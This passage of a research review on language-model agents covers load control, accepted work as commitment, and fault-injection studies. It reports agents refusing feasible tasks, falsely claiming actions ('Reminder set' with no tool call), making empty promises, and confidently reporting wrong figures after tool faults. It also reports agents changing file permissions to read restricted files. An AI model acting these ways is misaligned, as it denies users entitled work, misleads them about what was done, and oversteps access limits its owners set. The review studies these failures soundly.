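Several groups have built such limits for language-model agents, mostly to protect a shared model service. *HIVEMIND*, by Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), began with an incident in which 11 coding agents shared one access key and three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers believe all 11 would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart. Their program sits between the agents and the model service, where it limits how many calls run at once, slows down when errors or delays increase, and retries failed calls centrally.

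In tests with 10 to 50 simulated agents, 73 to 100 percent of agents failed without the program, and at most 18 percent failed with it. The researchers also replayed the original incident with one mechanism switched off at a time.

| Configuration | Agents that died, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| All mechanisms | 0 |
| No admission control | 0 |
| No tracking of the provider's rate limits | 0 |
| No slowing down under congestion | 1 |
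| No central retries | 7 |
| Admission control only | 9 |

Admission control made no difference when the other mechanisms were running and wasn't enough alone. Central retries mattered most, because they go out through one gate instead of all at once. But the numbers are small, and in the main experiment two agents died in the same scenario with every mechanism on. The agents and the provider were both simulated, and the agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from. In a trial with real models on local servers, every agent finished with or without the program, so the trial couldn't confirm the benefit.

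The evidence is better for limiting how many agents run at once. A model server keeps data about each agent's conversation in fast memory so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. When too many agents are running, it discards the data of those waiting for a tool and has to recompute it later. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCUR* that this recomputation took 49 percent of the total time in one run. Their controller admits two more agents at a time while memory use is low, and halves the number of agents when memory is filling up and the server often fails to find the data it needs.

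With the model Qwen3-32B on eight processors, the controller cut the time for a batch of 256 agents from 1,480 seconds to 362. The largest gain with DeepSeek-V3 was a factor of 1.9. A fixed limit on single requests slowed the Qwen3 batch to 2,049 seconds, because it could hold up an agent in the middle of a job until that agent's data was gone. An agent that limits its work should therefore refuse or delay whole jobs before they start. But the controller needs careful tuning. It admits more agents when memory use is below a set level, and when Chen and colleagues lowered that level from 20 to 10 percent, the same batch took 2,894 seconds, nearly twice as long as with no controller.

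An overcautious estimate can also waste capacity. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports tests of agents sharing 8 gigabytes of memory. Without admission control, the work took 16.7 percent longer and one run exhausted the memory. But a fixed forecast that overestimated the agents' needs kept many of them waiting while memory went unused.

HiveMind and CONCUR mostly make work wait. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal on a simulated model service. One rule delayed or refused requests according to their expected cost and never refused short ones. It refused about 5 requests per run, and the service completed 4.3 requests per second on time. With a gentler rule that refused nothing and delayed about 27 requests, the service completed 1.4 per second on time. The researchers conclude that mild rules can hide an overload in the queue. Part of the gain probably comes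 from the measure itself, since leaving out the largest jobs shortens the run and raises the number completed per second.

A language model could also set the rules itself. Zakerian tested this in *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), using a simulation of self-driving cars that send computing tasks to nearby servers. Some tasks, such as detecting obstacles, are critical, while others, such as updating maps, can wait. A simple scheduler collects 40 tasks at a time, puts the critical ones first and gives each task to the server that can finish it soonest. It drops a task only if no server can finish it by its deadline. The scheduler completed 90.2 percent of critical tasks on time, compared with 83.8 percent for the best of 15 other methods.

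Zakerian then let a small language model, Claude Haiku, adjust the scheduler's settings, and compared it with a bandit, a simple learning rule that tries different settings and favours those that have worked best. Under steady load, neither improved on the fixed scheduler, and the bandit scored 90.1 percent. During a sudden surge of critical tasks, the language model raised the on-time share from 75.7 to 76.3 percent, while the bandit made no difference. The gain was statistically significant but was less than one extra task per run, and each call to the model took about three seconds. Simple arithmetic seems nearly as good for deciding what to accept, and is much faster.

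### The case against refusing

When an agent refuses a task, the user has to do it, find another agent or ask again later, and the agent's success rate doesn't include any of this. If an agent receives 40 requests a day, refuses 10 and completes 99 percent of the rest, its success rate is 99 percent, but it has done only 74 percent of what people asked for. An owner who sets an objective should therefore count refusals too.

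Refused work can also come back all at once. Google Cloud (2018) warns that when developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable once the freeze ends. An agent that refuses tasks for two weeks may face a similar rush when it starts accepting them again.

Capacity isn't always fixed, either. In the queueing example, an agent with 9.9 arrivals an hour takes an average of 10 hours to complete a task, including waiting time. A second copy of the agent working from the same queue would reduce this to about 8 minutes. For software agents, a second copy may cost only money, in which case adding one is better than refusing work. Refusal makes more sense when the copies would share the limiting resource, such as a provider's quota or the owner's time for approvals.

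For some overloads, better handling of calls helps more than refusing them. Zhang and Wang also tried attaching each retry to the call that was already running, so that it created no extra work. Service recovered, and every call during and after the burst got an answer, though some came late. The limit of 100 calls had left more than half of the burst calls unanswered. But attaching retries works only if the server doesn't cancel a call the moment its client gives up. When the server cancelled calls immediately, retries had nothing to attach to, and service didn't recover.

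The agent can also reorder its queue, but this delays the tasks that move back. When Zakerian put critical tasks first, the share of them completed on time rose from 85.1 to 89.6 percent, but for other tasks it fell from 84.5 to 73.1 percent. Yuan and colleagues compared two ways of helping short requests. Giving them priority more than doubled the delays for the slowest long requests. Alternating between short and long requests helped the short ones slightly more than priority did, and lengthened the long ones' delays by only 17 percent. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) describes another option, which is to keep refused work in durable storage so that it isn't lost.

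Finally, the owner may want to decide whether to refuse new work. Error budget policies allow this even in large companies. GitLab lets a team exceed its budget temporarily for a business reason if senior managers in both product and infrastructure approve. One team there has a target of 99.79 percent, which allows about 85 minutes of failure in 28 days instead of 20. Google suggests loosening a target that a service keeps missing if its customers are happy anyway.

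The same applies to the conflict between B and C. If C is checking in for a flight and B is sorting holiday photos, most owners would accept C and let B finish at hour 9. If someone else is waiting for B, the agent may first need that person's agreement. The agent can calculate that the tasks don't fit but often can't know which delay matters less. Asking the owner every time has limits, as Waymo found with its remote workers during the power cut. An owner who expects to be asleep can set a default, such as accepting tasks that pass the deadline test and holding the others until morning.

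## The case for treating accepted work as a commitment

An agent that runs 1,200 jobs a month with a 98 percent success target can fail any 24 of them and still meet the target. Suppose one of its jobs is to send a weekly sales report to the owner's accountant. If the report fails all four times in a month, the accountant receives nothing, but the failures use only a sixth of the error budget and the agent may still meet its target comfortably.

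People who regard accepted work as a commitment think the target ignores what the agent owes the accountant. The agent agreed to deliver the report, and 1,176 successes elsewhere don't make up for failing to do so. A supporter of service levels could reply that the owner should set a separate target for each person, but 2 percent of four reports is less than a tenth of a report, so the accountant's target would require every report to arrive. Percentages suit large numbers of interchangeable jobs, and one person's jobs are usually few and different from one another.

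Under this view, an agent may leave some accepted work unfinished. Much of the theory is about when it may stop and what it must do then.

### When an agent may drop a goal

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, summarises their definition. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes the goal is not yet achieved, wants it achieved, and goes on wanting this until it comes to believe one of three things:

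- the goal has been achieved;
- the goal will never be achieved;
- the reason for pursuing it no longer holds.

An intention is then a persistent goal to have done some action, knowing throughout that one was doing it.

On this account, the agent may stop working on the sales report if it has sent the report, if the sales data no longer exists, or if the accountant no longer needs it. An expired login to the sales database doesn't justify stopping, because someone can renew it. A more urgent request from somebody else doesn't either.

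A goal of delivering the report by noon on Friday becomes impossible once noon passes. The agent may then drop it, and the definition doesn't require it to tell the accountant. Cohen and Levesque added such a requirement for teams in 1991. A team member who discovers that a shared goal is finished, impossible or pointless must still make sure that everyone else on the team knows.

Jennings thought that definitions like these confused the pledge itself with the rules for reviewing it. He called the rules conventions, and wanted them stated separately so that the same pledge could come with different rules. One of his sample conventions is for agents that can't send many messages. It uses Cohen and Levesque's three reasons for dropping a commitment and adds duties to inform others. If the agent has finished, it tells everyone whose work is related. If it gives up, it tells those whose work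 can't succeed without the result and, if the communication channel has room, those who would have found the result helpful.

The accountant must be told that the report isn't coming because she can't file the company's tax return without it, but a sales manager who just likes to glance at it can be told later. Jennings also wanted both sides to know which convention applies, since someone who asks for a result usually also wants to hear when it is ready. But none of the three reasons covers a report that will be late but still useful, which is probably the most common case for an agent with a broken tool, so the agent's owner would have to add a rule for it.

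### One overdue report

Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* treats a commitment as a relation between two parties that can exist whatever either of them believes or intends. This suits language-model agents, because nobody has to settle whether a model intends anything. The debtor owes an action to the creditor, who need not be the person who benefits. In Singh's example, a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer, so the merchant is the creditor. A commitment can also belong to a wider organisation, such as eBay, which might penalise a seller who doesn't ship the goods.

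Most commitments are conditional. Suppose that on Monday the agent tells the accountant it will send the sales report by noon on Friday if she sends her expense figures by Wednesday. She sends them on Tuesday, so the condition is met and the agent now owes her the report. Singh calls such a commitment detached. On Thursday, the login to the sales database expires. If the agent doesn't send the report by noon on Friday, it has violated the commitment, even though a report at five o'clock would still be useful. The table shows the operations that can change the commitment.

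| Operation | Who performs it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The agent accepts the job on Monday |
| Discharge | Debtor | The agent delivers the report by noon on Friday |
| Delegate | Debtor | A bookkeeper with a working login agrees to write the report and becomes the new debtor |
| Assign | Creditor | The accountant goes on leave and makes a colleague the new creditor |
| Release | Creditor | The accountant says she can manage without the report |
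| Cancel | Debtor | The agent announces that it won't deliver |

If the accountant agrees to wait until Monday, she releases the agent from the old commitment and the agent creates a new one. If she assigns the commitment to her colleague, the agent must send the colleague the report and any warning about it.

Cancelling accepted work is different from being released from it by the person who is owed the work. In Singh's account of business protocols, an agent complies only if it discharges every commitment whose condition has been met. An agent that marks an overdue report "cancelled" on its own task list therefore still owes the accountant the report. If the agent delegates the report to a bookkeeper, the parties should agree beforehand whether the agent has to step in if the bookkeeper also fails.

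### How often to reconsider

An agent that never reviews its commitments may spend a day on a report nobody wants any more, while one that reviews them constantly gets little done. Jennings describes experiments in which Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested agents in environments that changed at different rates. "Bold" agents never reconsidered their plans, while "normal" and "cautious" ones reconsidered more readily. By Jennings's account, the bold agents did best in every case and the cautious ones worst, though he adds that a more sophisticated convention is much more valuable in a rapidly changing environment.

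The right frequency for reviewing commitments depends on how long a review takes and how often it finds something. If a review takes three minutes and discovering a withdrawn request saves two hours, reviews are worthwhile only if more than one in 40 finds a withdrawn request. An agent can raise that proportion by reviewing a commitment only when something relevant happens, such as a message from the creditor or a failed tool.

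### A price for withdrawal

In the mid-1990s, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed contracts that either side can leave by paying a penalty agreed in advance. They called these levelled commitment contracts, because the size of the penalty determines how strongly each side is committed.

Suppose an agent has agreed to do an analysis for $100, and the client would lose $50 if the agent withdrew. Then someone else offers more money for the same hours. The agent gains by withdrawing if the new offer, minus the penalty for withdrawing, exceeds $100.

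| Penalty | Agent withdraws for any offer above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | A $101 offer gains the agent $1 and costs the client $50 |
| $50 | $150 | The agent withdraws only if it gains more than the client would have lost, and the client is fully compensated |
| $200 | $300 | The agent turns down a $250 offer, although it could have compensated the client and kept $100 more than before |

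A penalty equal to the client's loss therefore gives the best result here if both sides act on their true interests straight away, but Sandholm and Lesser realised that they might not. Suppose the penalty is $50, the new offer is $155 and the client may also want to withdraw. If the agent withdraws now, it ends up with $105. If it waits and the client withdraws first, it gets both the $50 penalty and the $155, or $205 in all. If the client stays, the agent gets the original $100. Waiting is better if the client's chance of withdrawing is more than about 5 percent, so both sides may hold on to a contract that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser showed that contracts that allow withdrawal for a penalty can still leave both sides better off on average than binding ones.

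A personal agent rarely pays penalties, but its owner can still ask how much harm the other person would suffer if the agent withdrew from an accepted task, and whether the owner would be willing to compensate them. This test works less well when money can't repair the harm, as with a missed reminder to take medicine.

### Promising only one's own behaviour

In promise theory, which the computer scientist Mark Burgess developed from the mid-2000s for managing networks of computers, each agent is autonomous and can make promises only about its own behaviour. A server can promise to offer data, but it can't promise that a client will use it, so cooperation needs a promise from each side.

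The sales report depends on a database, a mail server and the accountant's own figures, none of which the agent controls, so it can't properly promise that the report will be in her inbox by noon. Instead, it can promise to request the data on Thursday morning, send the report once it has the data, check for a delivery error, and tell her by Thursday evening if the database is unavailable. She can then see what the report depends on before any of it fails.

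But the accountant wants a report, and a list of things the agent will try leaves her with most of the risk. An owner may reasonably insist that someone be responsible for the outcome. Burgess's rule is still a good test of wording because it catches promises made on behalf of other people, which customer-service agents often make.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

An agent may promise to do something later when its setup gives it no way to keep the promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment. For example, a chatbot without a scheduler may say "I'll remind you tomorrow", but it won't run again until the user writes. An agent may also offer to send an email without having an email tool, or promise that a colleague will call without any means of asking one. A checker can detect all of these from a single reply and a description of the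 agent's setup, without waiting to see what happens.

The researchers also counted two related failures. In an unanchored promise, the agent has the right tool but doesn't call it. In a false action claim, it says "Reminder set" when no tool call set one.

Researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay rent or a message when a software test finishes. They gave these requests to four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) in five setups. Nothing in the instructions indicated whether the agent would run again.

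| Setup | Replies that failed, four open models |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and memory across conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass work to human staff | 23.7% |

With no tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 percent of replies, mostly because it told users what it couldn't do. The other models failed in 35.5 to 59.7 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own, but bias towards itself is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

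The 45.9 percent figure is probably an overestimate. People who checked a sample disagreed with about three in ten of the judge's failure labels, often because the agent was only asking a question or declining. Tang and colleagues calculate that at least 31.5 percent of replies failed even if all such disagreements count as successes. The rate also depends on the choice of requests. About half came from templates, and replies to these failed more often than replies to requests taken from real voice commands. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, empty promises were rare because few people asked a chatbot to do anything later.

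An agent's role affected the kind of promise it made. When the models played a customer-service agent without tools, the main fault in 27.3 percent of their promises was that they committed a third party, which Burgess's rule excludes. For a general assistant, the figure was 1.3 percent. These promises disappeared when the agent could file a ticket for human staff.

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes. The first adds a few facts to the instructions, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second, a directive card, also tells the model to call the right tool now or say that it can't help. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. The table gives the results for the four open models. Over-refusal is the share of feasible requests that the agent declined.

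| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Directive card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Stating the facts has no downside and nearly halves the failures when the agent has no tools, but it doesn't help when the agent has a scheduler. The card removes most failures without tools, but with a scheduler it makes the models decline many reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting replies looks best, although over-refusal rose by 5 points in the memory setup. The same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results, which may make this method look better than it is.

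Rewriting replaces "I'll remind you at nine" with an honest statement that no reminder exists, so the user can at least set an alarm, but it doesn't set the missing reminder either. To keep the promise, the harness would have to send the model back to make the tool call.

### Whether agents remember what they undertook

An agent with the right tools can still forget to act. Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this ability with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent picks an everyday activity and decides whether any of its earlier tasks is now due. Some of the 81 tasks change or are cancelled during the week. Some cues appear only if the agent checks a clock, an inbox or another source.

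Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight setups. The table shows five of the setups. Results are averaged over the models, except in the last column, which is a total. The F1 score falls when an agent acts at the wrong time or misses a task that is due.

| Setup | F1 | Tasks from an earlier day done | Changed tasks done | Actions that weren't due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.0% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 199 |
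| Model keeps a to-do list | 62.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 134 |
| Model may switch on regular prompts to check | 65.1% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 178 |
| Prompt to check every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 489 |
| Coordinator with three specialist agents | 45.2% | 10.7% | 20.8% | 273 |

The best single result was 79.1 percent, by GPT-5.4 with optional prompts, though more recent models may do better. No setup got more than half of the changed tasks right, or more than half of the tasks from an earlier day. The earlier-day figures are rough, since each model had only seven of those tasks. More checking did not reliably help. Frequent prompts led to many actions at the wrong time, and the coordinator's team made far more checks than any single agent but did worse. When the cue was in a source other than the clock, no setup completed more than 16.7 percent of the tasks, so an agent that has promised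 to report when an approval arrives would do better to have ordinary software watch the inbox.

An explicit request helps a great deal. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mostly tested whether models act on facts that users mention in passing. For example, if a user puts a cello in a taxi's trunk and later says they have arrived, the model should remind them to take it. In one comparison, the researchers changed only the earlier message, so that the user asked for a reminder. These are GPT-4.1's success rates on this type of task.

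| Situation | Mentioned in passing | Reminder requested |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 57.4% | 100% |
| Short conversation, with another request at the crucial moment | 25.0% | 60.2% |
| 40,000 tokens of conversation | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| Both long and with another request | 13.0% | 40.7% |

An accepted job is most like the condition in the right-hand column, and the bottom row is closest to an agent's normal working conditions. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the newer GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave 98 percent of due reminders in short conversations without a competing request, even though users had only mentioned the facts in passing. But when the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly stayed silent only 44 percent of the time.

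The main problem is failing to act on remembered facts without a prompt. With 100,000 tokens of conversation, GPT-4o answered at least 98 percent of direct questions about earlier facts, but it acted on them unprompted less than 40 percent of the time. This is a good reason to keep commitments in a separate record and have software bring them up when they are due.

Bei, Liu and colleagues built such a record in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026). Their software stores each pending intention with the messages that support it, checks whether new events make it due, and retires it once the agent has acted or the user has withdrawn the request. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score on PM-Bench from 52.2 to 76.0 percent. When the software discarded its pending intentions at every new event, the score fell by only about 2 points, so much of the gain seems to come from other parts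 of the software, such as the check before acting.

### What to record and when to give notice

*PM-Bench*'s difficulties with changed and cancelled tasks suggest that a to-do list needs more than a description and a date. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes a minimal record with a trigger, an action and a status, which can be pending, done or cancelled. That is enough to start a job, but it doesn't show who is waiting for the result. A fuller record for the sales report might look like this:

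| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Debtor and creditor | The agent; the accountant |
| Result, and how to check it | November sales report; the totals match the database |
| Condition and deadline | Expense figures by Wednesday; report by noon on Friday |
| Source | Monday's message and any later changes |
| Mechanism | The scheduled job that will write and send the report |
| Permission | Read access to the sales data until 31 December |
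| Others who depend on it | The sales manager, weakly |
| Latest useful warning | 8 a.m. on Friday |
| Status | Pending, sent, confirmed, overdue, released or cancelled |

An empty "mechanism" field shows that a promise is empty or unanchored before the agent makes it. The permission needs a date because, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out, an action authorised last week may no longer be allowed today. "Sent" and "confirmed" are separate because, as Bei and colleagues note, taking an action doesn't prove that the user's goal has been met. When a commitment ends, the agent should mark the record as closed and keep it, an approach that *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) also takes. Otherwise nobody could later tell a released commitment from a forgotten one.

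The agent must notify the creditor as soon as it knows that it can't deliver, and before it delegates the work or tries to change the deadline. Deciding whether to send a warning is harder when the report is only at risk. If the accountant needs four hours to prepare her own estimate, a warning after 8 a.m. on Friday is of little use to her. Suppose that a missing report costs her $200 without a warning and $50 with one, and that an unnecessary warning wastes $10 of her time. If *p* is the chance of missing the deadline, a warning is worthwhile when 150*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 6 percent. If nobody has renewed an expired login by Thursday evening, the chance of missing the deadline is well above that.

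The threshold for sending a warning is much higher for small favours, and Jennings cautioned against telling everyone about every change. A warning leaves the commitment in force. The accountant may not have read it, so the agent should keep working on the report unless she releases it from the commitment. The fault that delays the report may also stop the agent from sending messages, so a separate watchdog should store the deadline and the accountant's address and warn her if the agent is down.

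## What agents notice and do when their tools fail

An agent can warn the accountant about a late report only if it notices that something has gone wrong. Researchers test this with fault injection, in which they break a tool mid-task and record what the agent does next. Their results help owners judge whether they can rely on an agent to diagnose itself and whether it should carry on after a fault.

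In 2024, Sun and colleagues gave language models a faulty calculator and found that they often accepted its wrong answers. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) lists other early projects, which changed tools' names and documentation or introduced faults into groups of agents. Some newer experiments are more informative because they measure separately whether an agent notices a fault, whether it changes its plan and whether it recovers.

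### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. The Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families each supplied two models, one that reasons at length before acting and one that doesn't. In four-fifths of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan arranged for one tool call to go wrong. The call timed out, the tool was missing, a parameter was renamed, or the call returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. In 226 trials the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, which left 1,694 to analyse.

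Another language model, which did not know whether there had been a fault, then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent was treating the result as a problem. It agreed with a human rater in 86 percent of the trials both rated.

| What happened to the call | Agent treated it as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Same tool called three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
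|---|---|---|---|---|
| It worked | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

Overall, agents treated 91.3 percent of explicit errors as problems but only 58.8 percent of wrong values. The second figure overstates how often they noticed wrong values, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of cases when the call had worked. If they make such unrelated reports equally often when a value is wrong, the share of wrong values they noticed, *d*, satisfies 0.268 + 0.732*d* = 0.588, which gives about 44 percent. The same correction lowers the figure for explicit errors only to 88 percent. The estimates are rough because there were only 24 tasks, and the 95 percent interval for the uncorrected 58.8 percent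 runs from 46 to 71 percent.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar pattern in agents' final answers. They tested four models on 30 tasks with real files and databases, in 2,100 runs with faults. In one task, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When data was incomplete in this way, 38.3 percent of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3 percent when the system denied permission to read a file. Agents rarely checked incomplete or malformed data, repeating the faulty call at most once in 91 percent of runs.

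These results weaken the case for relying on self-diagnosis. Agents are good at noticing explicit errors, but a short script that counts error messages can detect those too. Agents are much less reliable at detecting wrong values, where judgement would add something. They catch about 44 percent of them, though the script would catch none.

### Whether reasoning or instructions help

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its non-reasoning sibling on the same tasks and faults. The reasoning models treated faults as problems less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Recovery rates were about the same. The gap in noticing faults was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and small enough to be chance for DeepSeek. Part of the overall gap may come from the method, because the judge relied on what the agent wrote in its message. A model that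 spotted a fault in its private reasoning and changed course without mentioning it would count as not having noticed.

Some reasoning seems to protect against bad data. When Kaynar and colleagues made their agents act without writing out their reasoning, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent of runs, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. But extra reasoning may add little. In *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), two DeepSeek models given up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning completed 27 of 160 tasks with silent faults, the same number as without it.

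Extra instructions helped agents handle some tool failures but not others. In 480 of the trials, Kraishan added a line asking the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. This made no difference, as they noticed 59.6 percent of wrong values with the line and 60.6 percent without it. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool. This cut confident wrong answers after permission errors from 15 to 6 percent, but didn't reduce them when data was incomplete. An agent that computes a total from half a table is still following the instruction, because its numbers came from a tool.

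Longer instructions worked better in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers warned the model that tools might return bad data, listed what to check, such as implausible values and missing fields, and told it to stop and report if no tool could do a required step. On silent faults that a retry would clear, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 7 to 43 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6 to 28 percent. But these faults were designed to be detectable by common sense, such as a negative price. A sales figure that is 30 percent too low looks normal, so the agent would need a second source to detect the error.

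### Why noticing is not enough

Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the simulated systems in the same state as a separate, fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time, so recovery rates near 60 percent are within normal variation. Without this comparison between fault-free runs, every fault would have seemed to do serious harm. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9 percent.

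Kraishan calls this the only fault that retrying cannot fix, but also reports that each fault occurred only once and that later calls behaved normally. If so, a second call would have worked, and the agents did worse because they believed the error message.

Wrong values hardly changed the end state, but the end state doesn't show every error. If an agent misreads a car's fuel level, the car stays as it was, so the case counts as a recovery even though the driver gets the wrong figure.

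Agents recovered about as often when they noticed a fault (55.6 percent of trials) as when they didn't (55.7 percent). But this comparison combines different types of fault, and wrong values are both hard to notice and easy to recover from. Within a single type of fault, noticing raised the odds of recovery by about half. This advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, so some of it is probably because the models that notice more faults also recover more often.

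Panthi and Abdelfattah tested what an agent needs besides noticing a tool failure. Their program compares each tool result with patterns from normal runs, such as a certain price always being positive. If a result breaks a pattern, the program adds a warning and a list of other tools the agent could use. Across four models, the share of tasks completed rose from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. In a further test on two of the models, a warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. An outside monitor for a personal agent should therefore suggest a next step as well as report the fault.

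The program also missed many faults, detecting only about 46 percent of those modelled on the incidents in Wu's assistant. It caught 83 percent of those that broke a rule about numbers or other structured values, but only 22 percent of those inside plausible text. Where the researchers could trace a corrupted value, it spread to later steps about one time in five. About two-thirds of the runs where it spread still passed the benchmark's test, so an owner who counted only finished tasks would have missed most of this damage.

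### A fault mix from 57,240 bug reports

The researchers chose most of the faults in these experiments themselves. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, instead tried to match the faults that developers report. They studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. They collected 57,240 discussion threads about bugs and code changes from 1,774 public software projects. GPT-4o sorted the threads by the type and duration of the failure, and researchers checked a sample of 117. Most threads described no failure, which left 13,824 usable cases.

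Of these faults, 91.3 percent were permanent, 8 percent were intermittent, and less than 1 percent were brief. Explicit errors made up 71 percent, wrong or malformed results 19 percent, and delays or missing replies 10 percent. The mix probably overstates the share of permanent faults, because few people file a bug report about a timeout that cleared by itself. The researchers treat the mix as a stress test.

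Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between the agent and its tools and injects faults drawn from this mix. They ran 25 tasks three times each with two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. They tested each pairing of model and framework without the program, with the program but no faults, and with faults, for 1,350 runs in all. Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, although agents still finished more than 90 percent of runs. The table shows how the 450 runs with faults ended.

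| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Partial degradation: an answer of much lower quality | 56% |
| Unaffected | 7–19%, depending on model and framework |
| Graceful degradation, or a finished but worthless answer | 12–24% together |
| No finished answer | 7% |
| A plausible answer with little or no use of the tools | 6% |

Agents degraded gracefully in 12 to 24 percent of runs, the share left over after the other categories are counted. This may understate how well they did, because the scoring penalized honesty. One agent told the user that it couldn't reach its map-search tool and offered to try another approach, but it scored 0 on every measure. Another answered a unit-conversion task from memory, without calling a tool, and scored 9.3 for task completion. Iannillo and colleagues also class some polite refusals as "catastrophic", though someone who favours fail-fast design might call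 those refusals correct.

The larger model was no more resilient. It finished 91.1 percent of the runs that had faults, against 95.6 percent for the smaller one, and kept about the same share of its fault-free score. However, a permanent fault in this experiment affected every later call to every tool, so no agent could recover by retrying or switching tools. The fall in scores therefore mostly measures how much the tasks depend on tools, and the larger model had little opportunity to do better. This may also explain the contrast with Rabanser and colleagues, who found that most models kept nearly all of their success rate under injected tool faults.

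Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence about size, because many of their tasks had an alternative tool. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success without faults, but only 5 points in recovery from faults. The sample is small, and the models come from different developers, so they differ in more than size.

### Retrying temporary and permanent faults

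Retrying can fix temporary faults but wastes effort on permanent ones, and an agent often doesn't know at first which kind it faces. Each failed retry is evidence that the fault is permanent. Suppose a temporary fault has a one-half chance of clearing on each retry, as in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues. The table shows the chance that the next retry works if half of all faults are temporary, and if about 9 percent are, as in the MCP bug reports.

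| Retries that have already failed | Half of faults temporary | 9% of faults temporary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 0.6% |

An agent can reasonably retry once or twice after an unknown fault if the retries use few resources, but more are rarely worthwhile. It can often do better by reading the error, since "503 Service Unavailable" usually indicates a temporary fault and "403 Forbidden" a permanent one.

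The agents that Iannillo and colleagues tested did not make this distinction. After a failure, they switched to another tool 57 percent of the time, retried the same one 21 percent of the time, and otherwise stopped calling tools. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one case 12 times. In the reasoning the researchers examined, the larger model typically guessed that it had used the wrong parameters. It never worked out whether a fault was temporary or permanent. This is direct evidence against self-diagnosis, though it comes from one fairly small model.

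Kraishan's agents also often called the same tool again, but they nearly always changed the arguments. They repeated an identical call three or more times in a row in less than 2 percent of trials. Changing the arguments is the right response when a parameter has been renamed, but it doesn't help when a permission has been revoked.

Zhu and colleagues measured recovery for each combination of faults. They counted an agent as recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no other route existed. The results are averages for nine models, including GPT-5.5, all given the longer instructions.

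| | Fault clears on a retry | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong data without an error | 28% | 18% |

Agents can sometimes fix a permanent fault by doing something other than retrying. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on a file they couldn't read, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 10 to 82 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0 to 4 percent. The DeepSeek result is some evidence for self-repair, but on a real computer somebody may have restricted the file on purpose.

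### When continuing pays

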